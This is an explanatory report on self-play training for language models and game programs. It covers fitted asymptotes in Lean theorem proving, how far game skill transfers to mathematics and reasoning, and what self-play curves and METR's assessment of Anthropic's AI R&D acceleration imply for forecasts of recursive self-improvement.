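R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of targets solved so far, R₀ is the share at the start, and C is the number of attempts, which stands in for compute. A is the asymptote. When C equals C_mid, the solver has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how quickly the rest follows. If B is 0.8, then once C is far above C_mid, a tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the gap between R and A to about a sixth of its size.

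The formula has an asymptote for every positive B, so fitting it can't show that one exists. There must be one here, because the share of the list solved can't exceed 100%. It is unclear whether the curve levels off near 67% or much higher, and the data may not be enough to tell. The next table compares two invented curves of this form that both start at 40%.

| Attempts | Curve with an asymptote of 67% | Curve with an asymptote of 75% |
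|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| 1 million | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 2 million | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| 4 million | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 8 million | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| 80 million | 66.2% | 70.7% |

The first curve has C_mid = 1 million and B = 0.8, and the second has C_mid = 2.4 million and B = 0.56. Between 0.5 and 8 million attempts, the curves differ by at most about half a percentage point, or about 17 problems out of 3,323. At 80 million attempts, they differ by 4.5 points.

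The asymptote of 67.1% is also an extrapolation. Even if Self-Guided Self-Play had solved every problem that plain reinforcement learning solved, plus a tenth of the other 1,346, it would have reached only 63.5% after 8 million attempts. Its results at that stage were therefore at least 3.6 points below the asymptote.

Bailey and colleagues checked how stable their fit was. When they repeatedly dropped a random half of the data, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. When they removed the last 30% of the run, the asymptote fell by 1.6%. These checks show how sensitive the result is to the choice of data points, but they all use the same formula, so they can't show whether a different one would give a different asymptote. They also don't measure how much two runs of the same method would differ.

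The asymptotes, 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, differ by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of a single asymptote. If each had an independent error of 1.1 points, the difference between them would have an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1% and treat the asymptotes as a supplement to the actual results. The actual results are more convincing because the version with the guide was ahead at every stage of training.

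An asymptote of 67% is also weak evidence of how much room for improvement is left, because some of the targets may be unprovable. Software had translated them into Lean from ordinary mathematical language, and a bad translation can make a statement false. Bailey and colleagues removed statements whose negation a program could prove, then those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible, but kept the ones it was unsure about. If a fifth of the remaining statements were unprovable, the highest possible solve rate would be 80%.

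The score also differs from a measure of playing strength. It counts every target the solver has ever proved, so it can't fall, even if the solver later forgets the proof. A model that never learned anything would still raise it by making more random attempts, though self-play did beat a version that only made more attempts. The solver's success rate within a single round also rose steadily, so forgetting was not a serious problem. Because the targets are the training problems, the score suits someone who wants proofs of those particular theorems, but measuring gains on other problems requires a separate test.

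### A proof of exponential growth

Chen and Li (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of theorems a solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

In one model of self-play, the theorems of mathematics are points in a network. Two theorems are linked only if every solver of a given type has a similar chance of proving either one. Self-play begins with some theorems whose proofs are known. In each round, the solver trains on its current theorems, and the proposer picks a random linked theorem for each of them. The solver can usually prove the linked theorem too, because the two are similar in difficulty. The new proofs become training data for the next round.

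After t rounds, the number of theorems that the solver can prove reliably is at least

K · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

K is a constant that depends mainly on the starting theorems, and ε is the share of the training theorems that the solver may fail to learn in each round. κ describes how well connected the network is. If the links of each theorem in any finite set are listed, at least a fraction 1/κ of the entries must lead out of the set.

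A network that branches like a tree meets this condition. If every theorem has three neighbours and there are no loops, a connected group of n theorems has 3n entries in its list, of which n + 2 lead outwards. That is always more than a third, so κ = 3 works. A network shaped like a line fails the condition because only two links lead out of any stretch of it, however long, so the known stretch can grow by only one theorem at each end per round.

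Even in the tree, the guarantee depends on nearly perfect learning. With κ = 3 and ε = 1%, the bound grows by 10% per round and doubles in seven or eight rounds. With ε = 5%, it grows by 1.2% per round and takes 59 rounds to double. If ε is above 5.6%, it doesn't grow.

Other assumptions are just as demanding: the network of theorems is infinite, the proposer can list the neighbours of any theorem, and the solver learns each new set of theorems as well as the last, even as their range expands. A solver with a fixed number of parameters can't be expected to do this forever, for the same reason that a small Go network eventually stops benefiting from more games. Growth that is exponential per round also need not be exponential per unit of compute. In the worst case, the number of starting examples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) each round, or about 170-fold over 100 rounds if ε = 5%.

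The theorem and the Lean experiments are consistent because they involve different counts. Chen and Li count every theorem the solver can prove, including endless variations on simple arithmetic. Bailey and colleagues count successes on a fixed list. When their proposer had no access to the list, it kept producing difficult theorems that the solver could learn to prove, but the solver did no better on the list than with plain reinforcement learning. The number of theorems a solver can prove can therefore keep growing without progress on the problems people care about.

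Chen and Li recognise this weakness and suggest measuring the variety of a solver's knowledge by counting the theorems within a few steps of it. The difference matters when theorems form dense clusters with few links between them, because the condition for exponential growth may then fail. Suppose each cluster contains 100 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem has three links to other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 3% of the time. Chen and Li's improved proposer favours steps that bring new theorems within reach, and would leave about 75% of the time. Their proof of its advantage covers only very regular networks of this kind. The proposer is still an alternative to the guide, since it rewards variety directly and doesn't depend on a list of known flaws.

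### Detecting when a new round adds nothing

A developer would like to know that self-play is running out of new material before scores begin to fall. Wang, Li and colleagues propose a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers. They then calculate how hard the next round's text is for this model to predict, and subtract the same measure for the text it was trained on. If the new text is no harder to predict, they conclude that the new round has added nothing new.

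Wang and colleagues tested the measure by running R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on problems outside the training data peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level, and began to decline in round 9. The other signals they tracked, including entropy and the variety of the wording, did not clearly predict the decline. Their rule stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two consecutive rounds, which would have ended this run near its peak accuracy. They report the same pattern in five other methods.

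A gain of zero, however, can mean either that the problems have stayed the same or that their variety has collapsed. If the small model fits its data perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy from one to the next. The divergence is never negative, but a fall in entropy can cancel it. Suppose one round contains four kinds of question in equal numbers and the next contains only one of the four. The small model gives each kind a probability of ¼, so the new questions are exactly as hard to predict as the old ones. The divergence is 1.39 and the entropy has fallen by 1.39, so the gain is zero even though three of the four kinds have disappeared. Unchanged problems and lost variety are both reasons to intervene, but they call for different remedies.

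A positive gain doesn't guarantee progress either, because nonsense is also hard to predict. Without a guide, Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote convoluted theorems unlike anything it had written before, and these might well have scored highly at first. The measure detects new material, but a developer still needs problems with known answers to find out whether that material is teaching the solver anything useful.

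Several of these methods stall after a few rounds. SPIN peaked in its second, SPIF levelled off after its third, and R-Zero peaked in its fourth, whereas Self-Guided Self-Play went through its targets more than 230 times and was still solving new ones late in the run. But developers choose what counts as a round. One round of SPIF makes three passes over 50,000 to 100,000 examples, while one round of Self-Guided Self-Play makes about 27,000 attempts at its targets and trains on only some of the successful ones. Part of the difference in how many rounds the methods last may therefore come from the size of the rounds. Comparing the plateaus properly would require testing all the methods on the same unseen problems and plotting the results against compute.

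## How far skill learned by self-play carries over to other tasks

Developers who train language models on games hope the models will improve at other things too, whereas a chess program only has to be good at chess. "Transfer" can mean applying the same training method to a new game, starting again from random play. It can also mean using a trained network on a variant of its game, or training a model on one task and finding that it has improved at an unrelated one.

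### From one board to another

AlphaZero's method worked in chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, so the results don't show that the skill is general. The networks' design would also have made it difficult to share one network between games. An AlphaZero-style chess network outputs a number for each of 73 types of move from each of 64 squares, or 4,672 in all. On a 5×5 board, the same scheme has 49 types of move from 25 squares, or 1,225, so the chess network's last layer would be the wrong size.

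Rigaux and Kashima avoid this problem in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* by treating squares as points and possible moves as links between them. Their network, AlphaGateau, applies the same calculation to every link and gives each a score, so it can use the same parameters for the 455 links of a 5×5 board and the 1,858 of a full board.

Rigaux and Kashima trained a 10-block AlphaGateau network on 102,400 games of 5×5 chess, in which each side has five pawns and one piece of each other kind. Without any training on the full board, the network rated 807 ± 46 there, on a scale where the average of all the tested versions was 1,000. A small AlphaZero-style network reached only 667 after 128,000 full-board games, but Rigaux and Kashima had made little effort to tune it. A 5-block AlphaGateau network trained only on the full board matched the small-board network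 after roughly 2,560 games. The small-board training may therefore have helped only as much as a few thousand full-board games would have.

The network also carried over errors from its earlier training. In one published game it seems to undervalue a knight, probably because knights have less room to move on a 5×5 board.

After 25,600 more games on the full board, the 10-block network's rating rose to 1,876 ± 47. The 5-block network was about as strong after the same number of full-board games, and its training took roughly 40 hours less, not counting the 10-block network's time on the small board. Rigaux and Kashima did not train a 10-block network from scratch, which would have settled whether the small board saved any work, and they trained each network only once. They cite better evidence of a saving from Othello, where an earlier project trained one network on boards of several sizes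 about ten times faster than an AlphaZero baseline.

### From small games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, which uses three cards. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

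The training first subtracts from each result the average for that side of that game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3, so the model gets less credit for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each. Liu and colleagues then measured average accuracy on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

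| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two already had such training and gained far less. Lack of room for improvement can't be the whole reason, because Llama had the lowest score of all.

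Imitation improved Qwen3-4B-Base more than half as much as self-play did, though some of the gain from imitation may come from copying a larger model's reasoning. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped less than self-play, and training against random moves made the model collapse.

Skill at the games seems to explain little of the improvement. Self-play on only Kuhn Poker, a game small enough to solve by hand, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4 and produced nine-tenths of the full gain. Before training, the model did worse than a player choosing random legal moves in two of the three games, so it was probably failing to give valid moves. Part of what it learned may have been to follow instructions and end its reasoning with a usable answer.

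Liu and colleagues also argue that models learn a different skill from each game. Their poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, another game of chance, against the specialists in the other two games. But all three specialists won between 97% and 99% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the poker specialist's advantage depends heavily on the opponent.

Later work reports similar gains. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on SPIRAL, and its scores on the same six mathematics tests are all within 2.2 points of those for Qwen3-4B-Base after self-play. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses search to supply the training signal, as AlphaZero does. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Before training, the same model averaged 32.4 on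 SPIRAL's six mathematics tests. The choice of tests, or how they are run, can therefore change a base model's score by almost as much as training does. Both studies changed the training method, so neither exactly repeats SPIRAL.

### Snake and visual reasoning

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects. This was not self-play, because the model answered questions about positions that another program had generated. In Snake, it had to name the best and worst next moves.

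The table compares versions of the training on three groups of visual tests. CLEVR+ consists of arithmetic and spatial questions about scenes of simple 3D objects. The hints are reasoning instructions that GPT-4o wrote for the game prompt, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake, by imitation | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
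| Snake, rewards for random answers | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Snake, no hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with hints | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake and rotation, with hints | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |

Random rewards did almost nothing in the random-answer control, so the correct answers mattered. The control was needed because other researchers have found that even random rewards can improve a language model's mathematics. Without the hints, Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points, so most of the small gain depended on instructions that already contained some mathematical thinking.

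Training without games also produces large gains on CLEVR+. Six other models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with various kinds of reasoning data scored between 65.1 and 83.4. Even imitation training on Snake added almost 17 points, even though it made the model worse at mathematics and geometry. The original model probably had much of the ability that CLEVR+ requires but seldom used it.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat one trained on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry. The mathematics-trained model scored higher than theirs on one of the two geometry tests but only 3.8% on the other, where the original model had scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like the result of wrongly formatted answers than of lost skill in geometry.

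### Training language models on chess

Language models have had trouble learning chess, which should offer more to learn than Kuhn Poker. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A separate chess network scored each proposed move, so the models received partial credit for reasonable mistakes. All three still levelled off at or below 25–30% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for chess programs rated 1,800.

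Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the original models' lack of chess knowledge. When asked to give the position after one to five moves, the models were right 0% of the time. Imitating 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning made their explanations more thorough but didn't raise the plateau. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out that reinforcement learning could supply the missing knowledge. AlphaZero also started with no knowledge of chess strategy, though it had far more practice and used search. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether the chess training helped with other tasks.

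*ChessArena* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on chess, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Training raised the model's chess rating from 1,335 to 1,776, measured with the legal moves listed in the prompt. The model also improved on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles and a programming test, but its scores on other tests changed little.

Before training, the model was rated below 1,524, the rating of a player that chose legal moves at random. After training, it still solved only 10.5% of chess puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100, a program that imitates weak human players. The logic gains may come from a change in how the model works. In one published puzzle, the original model gave a short, wrong answer, while the chess-trained version tried different cases and backtracked when it reached a contradiction.

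### New skill or better use of an old one

Training on games may give a model a new skill or make it use an existing skill more reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this an active debate. Giving the models many attempts at each problem can help settle it, but measuring their average accuracy can't.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

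1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 61%, because the trained model solves B only a tenth as often.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on Absolute Zero, whose training on code also improves its mathematics. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts and worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly raises the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce.

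They also argue that self-play cannot reach a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. This rules out very little, since a language model normally gives every text some probability, however small. AlphaZero's untrained network also gave some probability to every legal move, so even before training it had some chance of playing superhuman chess. In practice, the limit is whether training can reach solutions that the original model is too unlikely to produce in a realistic number of attempts.

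By contrast, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles but no mathematics could then solve more hard mathematics problems, given many attempts. Imitation taught the model to plan, check its work and backtrack. Reinforcement learning then lengthened its calculations but made it less likely to abandon a failing approach. A reward for novelty preserved some of that flexibility and improved transfer to mathematics. The study covers only one starting model, which had presumably seen plenty of mathematics before the puzzles.

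In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models trained on proofs improved at other tasks when the reward depended on correctness. Rewards unrelated to correctness did not produce this transfer, and neither did imitating 100,000 correct proofs, so more practice at producing long answers is not enough by itself to improve performance on other tasks.

Most of the gain from games so far seems to come from models using their existing skills better. Base models gain much more than models already trained to answer questions, and a three-card game is enough to produce most of the effect. If games mainly bring out existing skills, transfer also has diminishing returns, because a model has only so much unused skill.

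### What people learn from game programs

People can also learn from a program's games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters then did better on new positions illustrating the same concepts. But the sample was small, and practice with that type of puzzle may account for part of the improvement.

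Go offers far more data. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored the decision quality of each move as 100 minus the percentage points it took off the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's top move. If the top move has a 55% chance of winning and the player's move has a 51% chance, the score is 96.

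According to Scientific American, the scores stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started using previously unseen moves earlier in their games. These moves became more common and more closely associated with good decisions, so Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a post by a competitive Go player, objects that the study covers only the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240. Earlier work with a similar measure found no improvement after move 60. The player attributes this to professionals memorizing the programs' usual opening patterns without understanding them well enough to play better later.

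Shin and colleagues tested for memorization by examining moves played after the whole board position became new. The post argues that this test doesn't work in Go, because players memorize patterns in separate corners. In one of the player's own games, the full position was new by move 7, but both sides were still playing memorized patterns at move 36. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that Go programs improved professionals' moves, but this doesn't resolve the dispute, because their 750,990 moves come from 25,033 games, exactly 30 per game, and so probably cover only openings.

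The objection weakens the claim that professionals became more creative, but it doesn't show that they stopped improving after move 60. As the post points out, decision quality exaggerates early mistakes. On an empty board, the player's program changed its estimate of White's chance of winning from 60% to 44% when White's compensation changed by one point. Once a player has only a 10% chance of winning, even the worst mistake can lower it by no more than 10 percentage points, so better play late in the game would barely change measured decision quality. A fairer test would measure the points lost by each move, which programs such as KataGo can estimate.

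### After the game score flattens

A model might keep improving at other tasks after it has stopped improving at the game, but the published experiments do not test this properly. Liu and colleagues chose 400 training steps because their models had roughly converged by then. The model won 52.3% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier at step 16, and 50.9% by step 384. If these percentages are treated as ordinary game scores, the gain per 16 steps had fallen from about 16 Elo points to 6.

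Game scores can rise without much transfer to other tasks. The win rate of the model trained against Gemini rose from 37.5% at step 128 to 62.5% at step 384, while its gains in reasoning levelled off. It had apparently found ways to exploit that opponent.

In some games, learning must stop once play is perfect. Two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, so they have nothing more to learn from the results. In Kuhn Poker, perfect players still win and lose because the cards are random. But once both sides play the best strategy, two lines of reasoning that lead to the same bets earn the same reward on average, so training on those rewards can't favour the better reasoning.

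Transfer can also slow before that point. The first 16,000 Snake examples raised the average score of Xie and colleagues' model by 11.0 points, but the next 20,000 added only 2.2.

A proper test could use Connect Four, where a solver can show whether the model has reached perfect play or stopped improving short of it. Researchers would continue training well past the plateau, repeat the run several times, and test saved versions of the model on the same unseen problems, allowing one attempt per problem and then many. The test set would have to be large, because at 40% accuracy a single score has a standard error of one percentage point even with 2,400 independent problems.

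The experiment would also need control models that trained for just as long on something else. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a game-trained model with one trained on mathematics and another trained on code, using the same reasoning problems. Another control could receive random rewards once the game score flattened. If only the model with real rewards kept improving on the unseen problems, transfer would have continued after the gains in the game stopped. If that model also stopped improving on those problems, researchers could move it to a larger board. Renewed gains would suggest that the smaller game had limited its progress, while a continued plateau would suggest a limit in the model or the training method.

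## What the self-play curve implies for forecasts of AI progress

People have drawn opposite forecasts from self-play. Some expect AI to move through the human range as fast in other kinds of work as it did in Go, because AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players within days and kept improving. Others expect AI progress to slow down and stop, because the self-play curves flatten.

### AlphaGo Zero and the human range

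In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one better design might be enough. Hanson expected ability to come from a large stock of separate tools and knowledge, which many organizations would build up gradually.

AlphaGo Zero revived the debate in October 2017. Yudkowsky argued that it favoured his side, because the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and still became stronger than its predecessors, with a simpler design. Hanson replied that computer science has long produced general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed for human-level AI.

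Forecasting fast AI progress in general from the Go result requires assuming that human ability is not a natural stopping point in other tasks, and that an AI could get practice and feedback in them as easily as in Go. It also requires measuring speed by the length of a training run.

Progress looks much slower when measured over the whole history of a field. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, higher than any human rating before or since. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross a range that AlphaZero crossed in less than four hours. AlphaZero had 5,000 processors and decades of earlier research behind it. Its training time shows only how fast a finished method can work and leaves out the time people needed to invent the methods, which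 the 49 years include.

The same data support the assumption about human level. Programs gained an average of 43 points per year between 1957 and 2006, and 47 per year between 2006 and July 2020, when the best one reached 3,558. AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 1957 rating, but an error of 400 points would change the first average by only about 8 points per year. Since then, the measured rate of progress has depended on the time control. Between Stockfish 12 in September 2020 and Stockfish 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained about 42 points per year in the Computer Chess Index's short games and about 25 in its very long ones, where draws keep the ratings closer together.

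Chess and Go provide no evidence for the assumption about practice and feedback, because every game supplies both.

### Straight lines and feedback

The argument for a slowdown is that each equal gain in skill takes another doubling of compute, nobody can keep doubling compute forever, and every task has a best possible result, so progress must slow down and eventually stop.

It may not slow down for a long time. Suppose skill R rises by b points per doubling of compute C, and compute doubles every T years. If R₀ and C₀ are the values at the start, then after t years

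C = C₀ · 2^(t/T), and R = R₀ + b · log₂(C/C₀) = R₀ + (b/T) · t.

Diminishing returns to compute slow progress over time only when compute stops growing exponentially. If compute doubles every six months and each doubling adds the 66 points that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four, skill rises by a steady 132 points a year. If compute instead grows by a fixed amount each year, from 1 unit to 2, then to 3, the first year adds 66 points, the second 39, and the tenth 9.

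Better methods also raise the rating a program reaches with a given amount of compute. In his interview with Dwarkesh, Eric Jang says that KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. That is equivalent to 5.3 doublings of compute, or about 350 rating points at the Connect Four rate, though nobody has measured the rate for full-size Go.

In these examples, compute and methods improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the system's skill. The line bends if a more skilled system speeds up chip production or the search for better methods, or if the remaining improvements get harder to find. The table uses invented numbers for a system that takes four years to gain its first 400 points. The time for each later step is the previous step's time multiplied by the growth in difficulty and divided by the growth in the pace of research.

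| What changes with each 400-point step | Years for step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Pace doubles | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| Pace doubles, difficulty rises by half | 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| Pace doubles, difficulty triples | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

If the first step takes four years, AI doubles the pace of research at every step, and difficulty stays the same, any number of steps would fit into eight years, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on never exceeds 8. Some physical limit would end the acceleration first. If difficulty instead triples at every step, progress slows down despite the faster research. Feedback therefore accelerates progress only if the pace of research grows by a larger factor than difficulty does.

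A ceiling 2,000 points above the start would end progress after the fifth step in every row, but it would not affect how fast the system got there. To predict when progress will stop, a forecaster needs to know how far the ceiling lies above human level. A fitted asymptote, such as the 67.1% for theorem proving, is a poor guide to that. Chess had plenty of room above human play, as odds games also show.

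### The learning algorithm is fixed in self-play

Self-play already contains a feedback loop, because the network and the search improve each other. The curves still flatten, so within one run the difficulty of further improvement must increase faster than the loop speeds up.

A self-play program can't change how it learns. Its developers choose the training rule, network size, amount of search and game. KataGo's stalled 40-block network improved again after its developers cut the learning rate, and Ataraxos used new methods to surpass DeepNash at Stratego. AI systems that do research could make such changes themselves, and each change would start a new curve. A plateau in one run therefore doesn't limit what a series of redesigned runs can reach.

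It is less clear how far current systems can redesign their own training. Jang ran an automated research loop on his Go project. According to Dwarkesh's summary of the interview, language models were already good at running experiments and tuning settings, but struggled to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Suppose robots can reach every apple below two metres. The harvest jumps when the first robots arrive, but adding more robots of the same height soon stops helping because no apples are left within their reach. The gain continues only if better robots reach higher branches, and there is a feedback loop only if the apples from the lower branches help to build those robots.

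### How strong the feedback is

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists model this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They ask when AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Faster progress isn't enough to meet this test, since a company could also speed up by adding chips and staff every year.

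In their models, the answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For the core loop to work, more efficient algorithms must make AI much better at finding further improvements. If they mainly made a model better at customer service, the feedback would be weak. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down, as the row of the table in which difficulty triples shows, although some writers have assumed that automating all AI research would guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration.

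Another important elasticity measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for processors. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. People did nearly all the research in those years, so the data provide little evidence about how AI researchers would use scarce compute.

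### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely without an unusually large increase in inputs other than compute.

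Most project staff now think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

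That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analysis methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

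METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total did. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growing training compute and half from better methods. If compute kept contributing at its old pace, progress from better methods would have to become three times as fast for the total pace to double.

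Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with a lot of uncertainty, roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

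Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. He uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

L^0.55 · K^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute used for experiments. Tripling the pace with K fixed would take about 7.4 times as much labour. Tripling both inputs would have the same effect. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute to test their ideas. In the case where both inputs triple, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and any growth in human staff reduces AI's part of that.

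His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and training are separate uses of processors. But it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and outsiders can't check what the company did. If the company bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, part of the compute's contribution is an indirect effect of AI. But it makes sense for a regulator who could restrict experimental compute to count the contributions of AI and compute separately.

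Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

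Anthropic's redactions matter most for claims about diminishing returns. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

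METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

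Even if METR's estimate is right, a single doubling isn't enough to tell which row of the table applies. A one-time gain from better coding tools would raise the rate of progress once, while a self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising it. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so its record can't show what would happen if outside inputs stayed constant.

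### Data and verification outside code and mathematics

METR also warns that its estimate may be too high for work in general, because most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check. Salvaggio makes this his main objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Developers train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so rapid gains on those problems need not extend to the judgement that research requires. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished machine-learning papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognize when an approach had failed.

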